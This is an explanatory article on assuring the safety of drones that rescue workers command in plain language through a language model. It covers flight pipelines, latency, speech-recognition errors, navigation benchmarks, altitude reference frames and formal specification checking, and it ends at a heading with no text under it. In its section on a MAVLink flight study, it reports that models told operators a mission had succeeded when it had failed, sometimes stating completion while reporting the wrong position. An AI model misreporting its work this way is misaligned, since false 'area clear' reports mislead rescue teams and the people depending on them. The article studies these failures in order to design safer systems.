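# Safety assurance of language-commanded drones in disaster response

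## What is a language-commanded disaster drone, and what does assuring it mean?

A language-commanded disaster drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that a rescue worker directs in ordinary words, spoken or typed, instead of steering it with control sticks or drawing a route on a screen. A language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, turns those words into orders the drone's flight software can carry out. Assuring such a drone means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe it is safe enough for a particular job.

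Suppose a flood has hit a river town and something on the far side is burning. A team leader tells the drone, "Search the east bank below the broken bridge, stay out of the smoke, and be back in twenty minutes." An experienced human pilot could probably take off with only that instruction. But it includes no coordinates or altitude, and the drone's software has to get those from somewhere.

### From the words to the motors

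In the ordinary set-up, as NIST, the US standards agency, describes it, the operator works a handheld controller, which sends commands to the aircraft and receives images and other data back. Language control puts several more steps between the person and the aircraft. An *instruction* here is what the person says or types. A *command* is a machine-readable order such as "fly to this coordinate". The example goes through the system roughly like this:

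1. Speech recognition turns the team leader's voice into text.
2. The language model receives the text along with whatever else the system supplies, such as a map, the drone's position and the battery level. Some systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images too. The model has to settle which bridge is "the broken bridge" and where its east bank lies.
3. The model writes a plan: fly to the bridge, sweep the bank in parallel strips, keep clear of the smoke, turn back in time.
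4. Software converts the plan into commands.
5. The *autopilot*, the onboard flight software that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands, sets the speed of each motor.
6. Sensors measure the result, and the software updates the drone's position and its maps before the next decision.

Step 3 requires a calculation that nobody stated. Suppose the bridge is 1.2 km away, the drone flies there at 10 metres per second and searches at 5, and its camera covers a strip 30 metres wide. The flight takes two minutes each way, which leaves sixteen minutes for searching. In that time the drone can cover 4.8 km of strip, or about 14 hectares, with no overlap and no reserve. If the east bank is larger than that, the drone cannot do what the team leader asked, and the system should report this before takeoff.

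The commands in step 4 usually travel in a standard format. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) connects language models to the messaging protocol MAVLink. A ground computer uses MAVLink to order an aircraft to take off or go to a coordinate, and the aircraft uses it to send back its position, battery level and flight mode. The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use MAVLink on millions of vehicles.

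Designers choose how fine-grained the commands are. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey with several authors from the drone maker Autel Robotics, describes the trade-off. A stream of velocities allows precise manoeuvres but makes long flights hard to plan. Waypoints and set moves ("fly forward 2 metres") simplify planning but can produce clumsier paths. Waypoints also have a safety advantage, because a person or a program can check before takeoff whether any of them lie in the smoke, which is impossible with velocities the model has yet to produce.

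A language model can write the whole flight as a computer program, given only a description of the drone's functions. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of "survey the perimeter at 20 m", which a model converts into waypoints without special training. Free-form code is slow to generate, so the TypeFly system restricts the model to a tiny drone language with operations such as take off, move, rotate and sense. This brings generation under half a second, roughly a tenth of the usual time.

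Systems differ in how they use the model after takeoff. Of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, 12 use the model once, to write a program or a mission file, and then fly without it. Eight others call the model repeatedly and feed the results back to it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, tested a system that calls the model at every step. The model gets one camera frame, the instruction and its own last five actions, and returns one of four actions: go towards a point in the image, rotate, hold still and think, or declare that it has arrived.

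### Milliseconds and seconds

The autopilot's stabilising loops run onboard at hundreds of cycles per second, so they correct for a gust within milliseconds, whether or not the drone can reach the language model. The language model is far slower. Park and colleagues measured a median delay per step of 1.4 to 3.5 seconds for four large commercial models and 0.6 seconds for the fastest small one. A drone moving at 8 metres per second travels 11 to 28 metres while it waits for one of the large models.

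Ramos Silva and Burke consider delays of this size acceptable, because the aircraft stays stable regardless and the autopilot has its own fallbacks, such as hovering or flying home when the radio link drops. That seems right for a flight to a fixed coordinate, but less convincing when things move. In the simulated flights of Park and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most successful of the ten models overall and also the slowest. It succeeded with 87.5% of the targets that stood still in plain view, but only 47.5% of those that moved and started out of sight. GPT-5, which took 1.4 seconds a step, succeeded with 65% of those harder targets. Each figure rests on 40 flights, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but a slow model is clearly at a disadvantage when the target moves while it is choosing a heading. Smoke moves too, so a stable aircraft can still fly into a plume that was somewhere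 else when the model picked the heading.

*Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) treats this mismatch between a slow planner and a fast controller as an open design problem. A common approach is to divide the work. In the AirStar system, for instance, the language model chooses the task and conventional path-planning software computes the trajectory.

Timing is a second difficulty. The language model in Ramos Silva and Burke's system has no clock, so they had to add an explicit "wait" function. Without one, a model will issue the commands for takeoff and the next leg one right after the other, and the aircraft can fly into the ground before it has gained height. Other software therefore has to enforce a time limit such as "Be back in twenty minutes."

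### Position, maps and limits

Everything so far assumes that the drone calculates its position correctly. Its *state estimate*, the calculation of its position, speed and heading, always has some error. Outdoors, the drone relies mostly on *satellite positioning* (GNSS, which includes the American GPS). Beside a cliff or under a bridge deck, the signal can be lost or give a wrong position, and the drone then needs a substitute such as *visual-inertial odometry*, which estimates movement from camera images and motion sensors.

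Two maps depend on that estimate. A *hazard map* is a grid giving the estimated danger in each cell. It may change with time, and must do so for drifting smoke. A *belief map* is a grid giving the probability that a person or object is in each cell. After a search pass finds nothing, the probability in a cell should fall, though not to zero, because the camera may have missed someone. The size of the drop depends on the *probability of detection*, the chance that a pass finds a person who is there. If *p* is the probability before the pass and *d* is the probability of detection, the new value is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). A cell that starts at 20% drops to about 7% after an empty pass with *d* = 0.7.

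Chen and colleagues model the whole problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model consists of the true states of the world, which the drone never sees in full; the actions it can take; the probabilities with which actions change the state; a reward for each outcome; the possible observations, which include the instruction; and a rule linking observations to states. The task is to find the policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the history of observations, that has the highest expected reward over the flight. The drone therefore always acts on a belief about the riverbank based on partial and noisy data, and that belief can be wrong even when all the software works as designed.

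A *geofence* is a software boundary that the aircraft must not cross. Together with limits on altitude, speed, range and battery reserve, it forms the *safety envelope*. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks conditions like these during flight and can interrupt a manoeuvre. A person is usually involved too, either as a *human in the loop*, who approves every action, or as a *human on the loop*, who supervises and can intervene but does not approve each one.

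### What drones do in disasters in 2026

Disaster responders already use drones. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) lists at least 16 disasters with documented operational use, including Hurricane Katrina. It also reports what seems to be the first operational use of machine learning to grade building damage from drone images, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the computing took 18 minutes for 415 buildings, but getting the images from the field to the computers took about a day.

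Supply flights were prominent in the floods of 2026. After a glacier collapse sent mud down two Nepalese valleys in August, a crew tested a heavy-lift drone over the Trishuli River. It carried 59 kg on its first crossing, and a round trip took about three minutes. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) also reports that Nepal's police had four drones out on search and rescue, while China's fire and rescue service had 47 across the border in Tibet. China also had a large uncrewed aircraft providing mobile phone coverage from the air. In the Guangxi floods that July, according to the state-owned China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026), drones restored phone coverage and volunteers used dozens more to carry food and medicine.

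Fire services use drones heavily as well. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies use drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, while AI forecasts of fire and smoke are still being tested. The use of drones to put fires out is at an earlier stage. The fire district in Aspen, Colorado, is training on large drones that use AI to aim water or retardant, and may begin operating them in 2027. The manufacturer has so far used them only on prescribed burns, according to NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026).

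The fastest growth in the United States is in "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone flies to an emergency call ahead of the crew. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reports that over 1,000 public safety agencies had the necessary waiver by February 2026, though many of them may not be flying yet. In Gatlinburg, Tennessee, police and fire drones flew about 120 missions between September and mid-November, according to *Tenn. FD, PD launch 'Drone as First Responder' program* (Carey, 2026).

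Little of this is autonomous in any strong sense. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, an article from the US aviation regulator, licensed pilots deploy the drones, and a retired officer describes a rooftop box that opens and releases a drone on a pre-programmed route to the call. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a technology brief for US police, describes a few launches without a pilot's input. Miami Beach, for example, is testing a drone that flies to the position of an officer's body camera, though officers there still fly most missions by hand. Search and rescue, the job in the example instruction, is among the least automated kinds of police flying, and the brief gives it as an example of work for a local pilot who operates the drone manually on site.

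None of these services controls its drones with free-form language. As of December 2026, no known public account describes a rescue service routinely giving drones open-ended spoken or typed instructions that a language model turns into flight commands. Services do not publish everything they try, so a small trial may have gone unreported.

Language control of drones is still at the research stage, and most of the research is done in simulators. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of a system with a family of language models in the earlier literature, and only 9 involved a real aircraft. In their own tests, six models flew real quadcopters, more than in any earlier work, but the flights took place inside cages and a safety pilot had a radio override. Park and colleagues also flew small real drones and found that the results broadly matched those from the simulator, though delay and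 hardware limits mattered more. Related work without a language model is not much more advanced. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) presents a system that lets one operator supervise several drones without satellite positioning, but its trial with first responders was still being planned.

### Two kinds of harm

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Smoke across the route is a hazard, and so are a position estimate that is 30 metres off and a misheard word, though neither of those appears on a hazard map. A motor failure carries a much larger risk over a crowd of evacuees than over an empty river.

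The obvious harm is that the drone hurts someone, for example by falling on a person or hitting a rescue helicopter. NPR reports two conditions on Aspen's drones that address this risk. The drones may not fly over populated areas, and someone must watch them at all times.

The other harm is a wrong report from a flight that goes smoothly. The drone returns in nineteen minutes and reports the east bank clear, but a person is still lying there. In the earlier example of the cell that started at 20%, if thin smoke cut the real probability of detection from 0.7 to 0.3, the correct figure after the empty pass is about 15%, but the belief map shows 7%, and the ground team goes elsewhere. Manzini and colleagues came close to a similar failure after Hurricane Helene. To save time on a poor connection, a field team sent a reduced-size version of its aerial image, and the damage model graded 82.6%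 of the buildings differently than it later did from the full-size image. The resulting map would have looked normal, but the researchers checked the first results, judged them invalid and withheld them.

Reducing one harm can increase the other. A drone that turns home at the first trace of smoke is unlikely to hurt anybody but may leave half the bank unsearched, while one that continues finds more people and takes more risks. The usual research objective does not resolve this tradeoff. Chen and colleagues describe it as typically giving a large reward for reaching the goal and small penalties for lost time and collisions, so a policy that clips a tree and arrives can outscore one that turns back. This is a good reason to put the hard limits in separate software, where no reward can outweigh them.

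*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Flights in a netted cage with a pilot ready to take over are evidence of safety only under those conditions. To extend the claim to a smoky riverbank, someone has to test the differences or argue that they do not matter. Engineers present this argument and its evidence in a *safety case*. For the team leader's sentence, the safety case would need to show that the aircraft is unlikely to injure anyone and that "clear" means a person on the east bank would probably have been seen.

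## How does an instruction turn into the wrong flight?

An instruction can go wrong at any step between the team leader speaking and the drone reporting back, and most of these errors leave the aircraft flying normally. The drone may search the wrong riverbank, fly at the wrong height, or return and report an unfinished search as complete. The autopilot cannot detect these errors because every command it received was valid.

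### Misheard words

Engineers score speech recognition by its *word error rate*, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number spoken. If the software transcribes "east bank" as "west bank" in the 19-word example instruction, the word error rate is 1/19, or about 5%. That would normally count as a good transcript, but the drone would search the wrong side of the river.

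Clear speech is hard to capture at disaster sites. Rotors and generators drown out quieter consonants. A handheld radio typically passes only frequencies between about 300 and 3,000 hertz, while much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f" is higher. A breathing mask muffles the voice and adds the hiss of air.

The best-known measurements in real noise come from a 2015 contest, which Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2017) describe in *The third 'CHiME' speech separation and recognition challenge*. People on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions read sentences aloud to a tablet with six microphones. The organisers' system got 33.4% of words wrong, and the best entry got 5.8%. That is still a lot for an instruction in which most words matter. If errors were independent, a 19-word instruction would be transcribed correctly about one time in three (0.942^19 ≈ 0.32).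 Real errors cluster, so the true share of correct instructions would be higher.

Accent and dialect also affect recognition errors. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on recorded interviews and found average word error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved a great deal since both studies, so the figures show which conditions increase errors rather than how often current systems fail. Neither study tested speech with rotor noise, over radios or through masks.

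A language model can repair some mishearings, but the dangerous ones are those that produce another sensible instruction. If the transcript reads "broken ridge" and the map shows a river with a bridge, the model can easily guess "broken bridge". A mistaken "west bank" is harder to repair, because the river has a west bank.

All the flight and navigation tests discussed below started from written text, so their success rates don't reflect speech errors. A spoken system would do somewhat worse.

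### Which bridge?

Even with a perfect transcript, the drone has to work out which bridge "the broken bridge" refers to, and a flood may have broken two. By "below", the team leader probably means downstream, but the word could also mean underneath, where the drone may lose its satellite signal. Chen and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity a primary challenge, since the model has to match a loose description to objects that may be hidden from the camera or only implied.

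The usual tests hardly measure whether a drone has flown to the wrong target. *RACO* (2026), a paper on inspection flights, points out that most methods are still scored on coordinates, with no explicit check on whether the drone confused its target with another object of the same kind. Several benchmarks count a flight as successful if it ends within 20 or 25 metres of the goal. Under a 20-metre rule, a drone sent to a road bridge could pass by stopping at a railway bridge 15 metres away, or on the wrong bank of a narrow river.

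Wording alone can change the result. In *Fly as Instructed*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their system in simulation, where it carried out 80.6% of 500 single instructions. When given 500 pairs of differently worded instructions with the same meaning, it carried out both versions in only 38.2% of pairs. Even if one version succeeded in all the remaining pairs, the average success rate per instruction would be 69.1%, still below 80.6%. The paired tasks may have been harder, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But three rival systems carried out both versions in only 5.2% to 9.2% of pairs, so the weakness is general.

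The opposite test used pairs of instructions that start from the same position but differ in meaning, as "pass the tree on the left" and "pass it on the right" do. The system carried out both instructions successfully in 56.4% of pairs. A system that ignores the instruction and flies towards the most prominent object in the picture would do badly on this test. Such shortcuts are a known problem in models that turn images and text into movement.

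A rescue team's successful rehearsal with one phrasing is weak evidence that the drone will respond correctly to another, and a tired team leader is unlikely to use the same words every time.

### Finding the place by sight

In *vision-language navigation*, the drone receives a description and uses its camera to find the way. Reported success rates for recent systems range from 11% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from how hard the tests are.

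The highest figure comes from *KinoUAV* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which the software gives the drone the target's true direction and distance, such as "front-left 100m", for most of the flight. The cue disappears only when the drone is within 5 metres of a point 12 metres above the target. The drone then has to find the object from a description, and finishing within 6 metres counts as success. This is a fair test of flying to a known bridge without hitting anything, but it is weak evidence about searching for a missing person, because nobody can give the drone that person's direction and distance.

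*LongFly* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder task, with routes of 50 to 400 metres and a written description of the target. In familiar surroundings, its system reached 36.4% of targets, while human pilots reached 94.5%. On new maps, the system reached 11.3%.

*WorldVLN* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on short manoeuvres such as approaching, landing and circling an object, and reports that long routes still need work. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on the drone itself, which matters where the phone network is down.

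| System | Simulated test | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | familiar maps, direction supplied | ends within 6 m | 89.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | new maps, direction supplied | ends within 6 m | 64.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 521 mixed tasks | reaches the goal | 83.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | short outdoor manoeuvres | completes the manoeuvre | 78–79% |
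| Zhao and colleagues | indoor flights | completes the flight | 41.8% |
| *OpenFlyV2* | familiar environments | stops within 25 m | 62.9% |
| *OpenFlyV2* | new environments | stops within 25 m | 52.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | long routes, full unfamiliar set | ends within 20 m | 24.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | long routes, new maps only | ends within 20 m | 11.3% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tests differ. WorldVLN scored about 79% on its developers' outdoor test but reached the goal in only 45.3% of flights when Zhou and colleagues ran it on their own test. The drop in a system's score on new maps is more informative because only the place changes. It is also relevant to disaster response, since a flood or an earthquake makes every map to some extent new. Yang and colleagues' drone scored 25 percentage points lower on new maps.

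A success rate can also include flights in which the drone hit something. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 436 of 521 flights reached the goal, but in only 399 of those was it certain that the drone had touched nothing on the way. Yang and colleagues' drone hit something in 6.0% of flights on familiar maps and 8.9% on new ones, at an average speed of about 1.7 metres per second. If flights are independent, a team flying ten missions at the 8.9% rate would have about a 61% chance of at least one collision.

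Training a model for the task greatly improves its performance. Qwen3-VL-8B, the general-purpose vision-language model in Yang and colleagues' system, succeeded in 3.7% of flights and collided in 32.8% before they trained it on navigation data. Zhou and colleagues trained their own model further on successful detours around obstacles in reconstructed 3D scenes. In 170 flights designed to test obstacle avoidance, this cut the share with a collision from 64.1% to 17.1%, so the drone still collided in about one flight in six.

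#### Knowing when to stop

Many flights fail because the drone does not stop at its target. In familiar environments, Jiang and colleagues' drone came within range of the target at some point in 65.9% of flights but ended within range in only 36.4%. Zhou and colleagues' basic system reached 54.5% of its goals but never stopped correctly.

Their remedy was a component that tracks which parts of the instruction the drone has completed. For each important word, it estimates the probability *m* that the drone has already satisfied that part, then adds a term proportional to log(1 − *m*) to the score that decides how much attention the word gets. As *m* approaches 1, this term becomes strongly negative and the word stops influencing the flight. The drone stops when the estimate for every clause has stayed above a threshold for several decisions in a row. With this component and the obstacle training,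 correct stops rose from zero to 77.0%.

Marking each task as done and moving on to the next suits instructions made of tasks that end, such as passing three trees in order. But "stay out of the smoke" has to hold for the whole flight. If the software marked it as done after the first plume, the drone would stop following it, so a limit like that belongs outside the list of tasks.

Evidence from real aircraft is limited. Zhou and colleagues flew each of six tasks once. Zhao and colleagues present two representative flights, with the model running on a remote server.

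### Whose left, and height above what?

The systems of Zhou and Zhao and their colleagues produce movements relative to the aircraft, given as distances forward, sideways and up, plus a turn. "Left" therefore means the drone's left, which matches the operator's left only when the two face the same way. If their headings differ by an angle φ, the two readings of "go *d* metres left" end 2*d* sin(φ/2) metres apart. For a 20-metre move, the gap is 28 metres when the drone is flying at right angles to the operator's line of sight, and 40 metres when it is flying back towards the operator.

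Rivers add a third convention, because hydrologists name the left and right banks as seen by someone facing downstream. Saying "east bank" avoids the ambiguity. The test missions of Ramos Silva and Burke also give directions by compass, so their results do not show how often a model would misread "left". But their interface has separate functions for movements in different reference frames, because they regard a wrong guess about the frame as a flight-safety error.

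Height is worse. Drone software can measure it from mean sea level, from the launch point or from the ground directly below, and one common coordinate system counts downwards, so that 20 metres up is −20. Suppose the team launches from a levee 180 metres above sea level and wants the drone at 20 metres:

- Measured from the launch point, 20 is correct over the levee. Over a bank 12 metres lower, the drone is 32 metres up and sees less detail. Over a slope 25 metres higher, the same setting would put it 5 metres inside the hill.
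- If the software reads 20 as height above sea level, the target lies 160 metres under the levee.
- In the downward-counting system, a missing minus sign puts the target 20 metres underground.

Ramos Silva and Burke mixed up height references five times while writing their server, the program that sits between the language model and the autopilot. Each time, the error turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. A better language model would not have prevented these faults, because they were in the researchers' code. In one case, the reference point itself had moved. The autopilot resets its zero height to wherever it last armed its motors, so a drone that lands on a roof and takes off again may measure heights from the roof.

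The instruments can be wrong too. On one real quadcopter, nearby electronics heated the barometer, which estimates height from air pressure. At takeoff, air from the propellers cooled it, and each degree of cooling registered as a climb of 0.5 to 0.9 metres. The autopilot corrected for the false climb by descending, while every altitude display stayed steady. A language model reading those displays would have reported the wrong height even if it relayed the readings accurately.

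### Ten missions, eleven models

An early benchmark, *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024), examined the risks of letting language models control drones. It covered threats to people, objects and infrastructure, and breaches of regulations. Models that were better at writing code often did worse on safety, and even with careful prompting, they were poor at spotting harm that the user had not intended. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

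Ramos Silva and Burke's 2026 study measured complete flights. Each trial went as follows:

1. A test program sent the model one paragraph of plain English, a short standing prompt and descriptions of 98 functions it could call, such as taking off or reading the position.
2. The model asked for a function. The server checked the request, passed it to the autopilot and returned the result, and the model chose its next step.
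3. The trial ended when the model declared the mission finished or reached a limit, such as 90 exchanges, 250 function calls or 30 minutes.
4. Other software decided whether the mission had succeeded, using position data and logs that the model could not alter. The model's own account did not count.

A typical mission reads "Fly the drone to a point 60 metres due north". Six of the ten missions were ordinary jobs: hover and land, fly to a point, fly a square, upload and run a route, return to the launch point, and change an autopilot setting and restore it. Two tested the guards against dangerous orders. The other two, a flight to the nearest hospital and a long survey, ran in separate trials.

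The eleven entries came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and included one model twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Every entry flew the first eight missions five times on simulated versions of each of the two main open-source autopilots, which gave 863 scored trials.

On ArduPilot, the models completed between 75.9% and 100% of the six ordinary missions, and eight of the eleven completed at least 90%. On PX4, they completed between 60% and 100%, and seven completed at least 90%. A fixed script with no language model completed all eight missions it could run, so the missions were feasible.

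Much of the difference between autopilots came from uploading a route. Five models succeeded in all five attempts on ArduPilot, while on PX4 three did and three others failed every time. Part of the gap came from a server fault, which the researchers fixed before rerunning the affected trials. In the remaining failures, the drone climbed but stayed above its launch point.

Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, using the study's own method for 95% confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also changed four scoring or test settings after some flights, and each change could only help the models. They disclose this and show that it had little effect on the overall results. The completion rates also describe an earlier generation of models, since newer ones have been released.

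The missions are also much easier to interpret than the team leader's sentence. They give distances in metres and directions by compass, and none requires working out which bridge is meant. The hospital mission came closest to ambiguity, because the model had to look up a destination through a map service and then fly there and back. It succeeded in 37 of 51 scored trials on ArduPilot. An early round of the same mission had failed mostly because of three faults in the server.

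### Keeping time

In the hover mission, models had to hold the drone steady for "about ten seconds". The hold was within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 simulated flights. Hold times ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3. All 110 flights still passed because the scoring checked height and landing but not duration, so the pass rate overstates how well the models performed this mission.

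The cause is that the model has no function for waiting a set number of seconds. The waiting function that Ramos Silva and Burke added only lets it wait for a movement to finish. The model can only pass the time by making other requests, such as for the drone's position, so the length of a hold is roughly the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. In nine flights, a single message from the model contained both the announcement of a ten-second wait and the command that ended it, so no time passed between them.

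The simulated hold times depended much more on the model than on the autopilot. The median ranged from 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 18.1 for Claude Opus 5, but was 8.25 seconds with one autopilot and 8.43 with the other. On the real aircraft, hold times also depended on the hardware. Reading the position took about 0.13 seconds on one drone and 1.13 on the other, so the same model counting the same number of readings held for different times.

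Better instructions kept the drone from ending a hold too early, but not from holding too long. On four real flights where the prompt specified only a ten-second hold, the drone held for between 2.6 and 5.1 seconds. On five others, the prompt included an instruction to keep checking until the time had passed. All five holds lasted long enough, but they were 1.5 to 8.3 times as long as required, and the longest was 41.3 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a model can guarantee a minimum time but not a deadline. The models missed the deadline both times a prompt set one on the real aircraft.

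"Be back in twenty minutes" sets a deadline. An error of a few seconds would not matter, but a model without a clock cannot distinguish eight elapsed minutes from eighteen. It is also unclear when the twenty minutes begin. If the team leader speaks at 14:00 and the drone takes off at 14:05, it is due back at either 14:20 or 14:25. Someone has to settle that before takeoff so that the software has a clock time to enforce. Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add a timestamp to every reading and a way to wait for a set time, which should remove much of the problem, whereas a newer model alone would not.

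### Successes that did not happen

Across the whole study, including smaller sets of trials with other models and on real aircraft, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported success to the operator. For a search team, these false reports are the most worrying result in the study, because a false "bank clear" sends people elsewhere.

In 30 of the 62 cases, the model was repeating a false success message from the researchers' server. In the other 32, the model made the false claim itself. In one trial, the model ended with "MISSION COMPLETE" and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

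The largest group of failures shows how responsibility can be shared. In 20 trials, the model ordered a movement, received a success message and immediately sent the next command. The message meant that the autopilot had accepted the order, but the drone had not yet arrived. The function's description explained this and included an instruction to check for arrival, but the model did not check and reported success in all 20 trials. In another 16 trials, the server accepted a route and reported that the flight had started, but the drone never flew it. The model repeated the server's false report of completion in 10 of them.

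False reports were concentrated where the error was hidden from the model. In the categories where the error message was visible, 18 trials failed and none produced a false report. Models also recovered from many visible errors. On ArduPilot, 46 of the 67 ordinary trials with at least one rejected or failed request still completed their mission, as did 39 of 74 on PX4. Clear and truthful error messages therefore help considerably, perhaps as much as a better model would.

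The long survey combines all of this. The drone had to fly a back-and-forth pattern of sixteen points, reaching about 120 metres either side of the launch point, then return and land. With a language model supervising, three of nine scored trials passed, one of them only because the researchers raised the limit on the number of exchanges.

Ramos Silva and Burke blame where the system kept its *mission state*, the record of where the flight began, which legs the drone had flown and what counted as finished. The server stored only the current leg, and the rest existed only in the model's *context*, the running text it works from. Yet the server's messages used words such as "mission complete", though it had no data to show that the whole mission was finished. A model that relied on these messages could stop early and report that the survey was complete.

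For comparison, they ran a similar survey in which the server held the mission state and the autopilot held the route. Partway through, they killed the program that had started the flight. Nothing was connected to the server for about four minutes, but the drone continued the survey. It completed 27 of the 28 items on its list. The last item was the return, which ended with the drone landed and its motors off.

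That comparison is imperfect because a fixed script started the successful flight, with no language model involved, while the models had to build the route as well as supervise it. Each model also flew the long survey only once. When the researchers corrected the server's false completion message in the shorter route missions, some models still failed to fly the route. Badly placed mission state and the models' limited ability therefore each explain some of the failures.

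They advise that whichever part of the system holds the mission state should also report on it, which still seems right. For the east bank, ordinary software would keep the list of strips, the launch point and the return time. It would report the search as finished only when the drone had flown every strip and landed at the launch point. Engineers could test that rule thousands of times without a language model or an aircraft.

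## How can an instruction be checked before the drone acts on it?

To enforce an instruction such as "stay out of the smoke", software needs a condition that is either true or false at each moment of the flight. A language model can translate the instruction into such a condition in a formal language, and a planner can then look for a path that provably satisfies it. The proof does not show that the condition matches what the team leader meant, so the drone also needs a way to ask the leader.

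### From a sentence to a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on place and time. It starts from simple conditions on the drone's position or speed, such as "at least 20 metres from the smoke". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that apply over a time window:

- *Always* requires a condition to hold at every moment in the window.
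- *Eventually* requires it to hold at one moment or more.
- *Until* joins two conditions. The second has to become true at some moment in the window, and the first has to hold up to that moment.

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, trained a language model to write such formulas from plain English. With times in seconds after takeoff, the team leader's sentence might become:

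- always [0, 1200]: outside the smoke
- eventually [0, 1200]: in strip 1 of the east bank, and the same for every other strip
- always [1200, 1200]: at the launch point

The last line is easy to get wrong. The obvious translation of "be back in twenty minutes", "eventually [0, 1200]: at the launch point", is already true at takeoff because the drone starts there. A planner could satisfy it and still leave the drone at the far end of the bank when the time runs out. "Until" is useful for rules about order that the team leader would take for granted, such as "not over the river until above 30 metres".

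STL also gives each path a score, its *robustness*, which measures the margin by which the path meets the formula. Suppose the drone must stay at least 20 metres from the smoke, and at four moments it is 45, 32, 24 and 38 metres away. The margins are 25, 12, 4 and 18 metres. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin in the window, here 4 metres. For "eventually", it is the largest, because the drone needs to meet the requirement only once. When "and" joins several requirements, the robustness is the lowest of their scores. A negative score means that the path breaks the formula.

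In this example, the margin for error is 4 metres. If the smoke map or the drone's estimate of its own position is off by 5 metres, the drone may break a rule that it satisfied in the check. The score also measures distance, not time, so a drone that lands with one second to spare can score as well as one that lands five minutes early.

### Finding a path, or finding that none exists

Ping and colleagues turn the formula into an optimisation problem:

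1. The planner divides the flight into time steps, which lasted one second in the simulations. At each step it can choose an acceleration, and simple physics gives the next position and speed. The simulated drone could fly at up to 5 metres per second and accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared.
2. For each part of the formula and each time step, the planner adds a yes-or-no variable that records whether that part holds. "Always" needs a yes at every step in its window, and "eventually" needs at least one.
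3. The planner requires a yes for the formula as a whole.
4. A solver searches for accelerations that meet all these constraints. Among the possible paths, it prefers those with a large margin and little control effort. The method is called *mixed-integer linear programming*, because it mixes whole-number choices with continuous quantities.

Any path the solver returns satisfies the formula at every time step, if the map and the physics model are accurate. At top speed the drone travels 5 metres between time steps, so its path could still cut across the corner of a zone between steps unless the planner adds a buffer.

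The problem also grows with the length of the flight. The deadlines in the paper's examples range from 20 to 60 seconds. A twenty-minute flight has 1,200 one-second steps, so a formula with 20 parts would need 24,000 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. A real search would probably need to use longer steps or be planned in stages.

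When no path exists, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, in which dropping any one would allow the rest to be satisfied. Other software traces each constraint back to the part of the formula and the moment it came from. In one test, the drone had to avoid an obstacle at all times and reach a goal within 20 seconds, but the obstacle lay directly between the drone and the goal. The simulated drone can cover at most 87.5 metres in 20 seconds from a standing start, and the detour took too long. The software traced the conflict to the deadline.

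The next step is *specification repair*, in which the system changes the formula just enough to make it achievable. For each conflict, a language model chooses whether to relax the time limit or the condition itself, for example by accepting a larger goal area. The optimiser sets the amount, with a penalty on any relaxation. In the test, the model chose the time limit, and the optimiser extended it from 20 seconds to 30. The planner then solved the new formula from scratch and found a path around the obstacle.

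The options given to the language model never include obstacles or no-fly zones, so it cannot relax these constraints even by mistake. This is a much stronger safeguard than prompting the model to respect them.

The rule that deadlines are negotiable is less convincing in a disaster. Suppose the east bank needs 6 km of search strips. At the speeds used earlier, searching takes 20 minutes and travel takes four, so the repair would extend the deadline from 20 to 24 minutes. That may be fine if the team leader only wanted a quick answer. But if the 20-minute deadline was set by the battery, or by a helicopter due at the site, it is as much a safety limit as the smoke, and somebody has to mark it as one before the repair runs. Only the search area can then be relaxed, and the team leader should make that choice. Ping and colleagues' repair is automatic and doesn't require the operator to approve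 the new formula.

### How often is the formula right?

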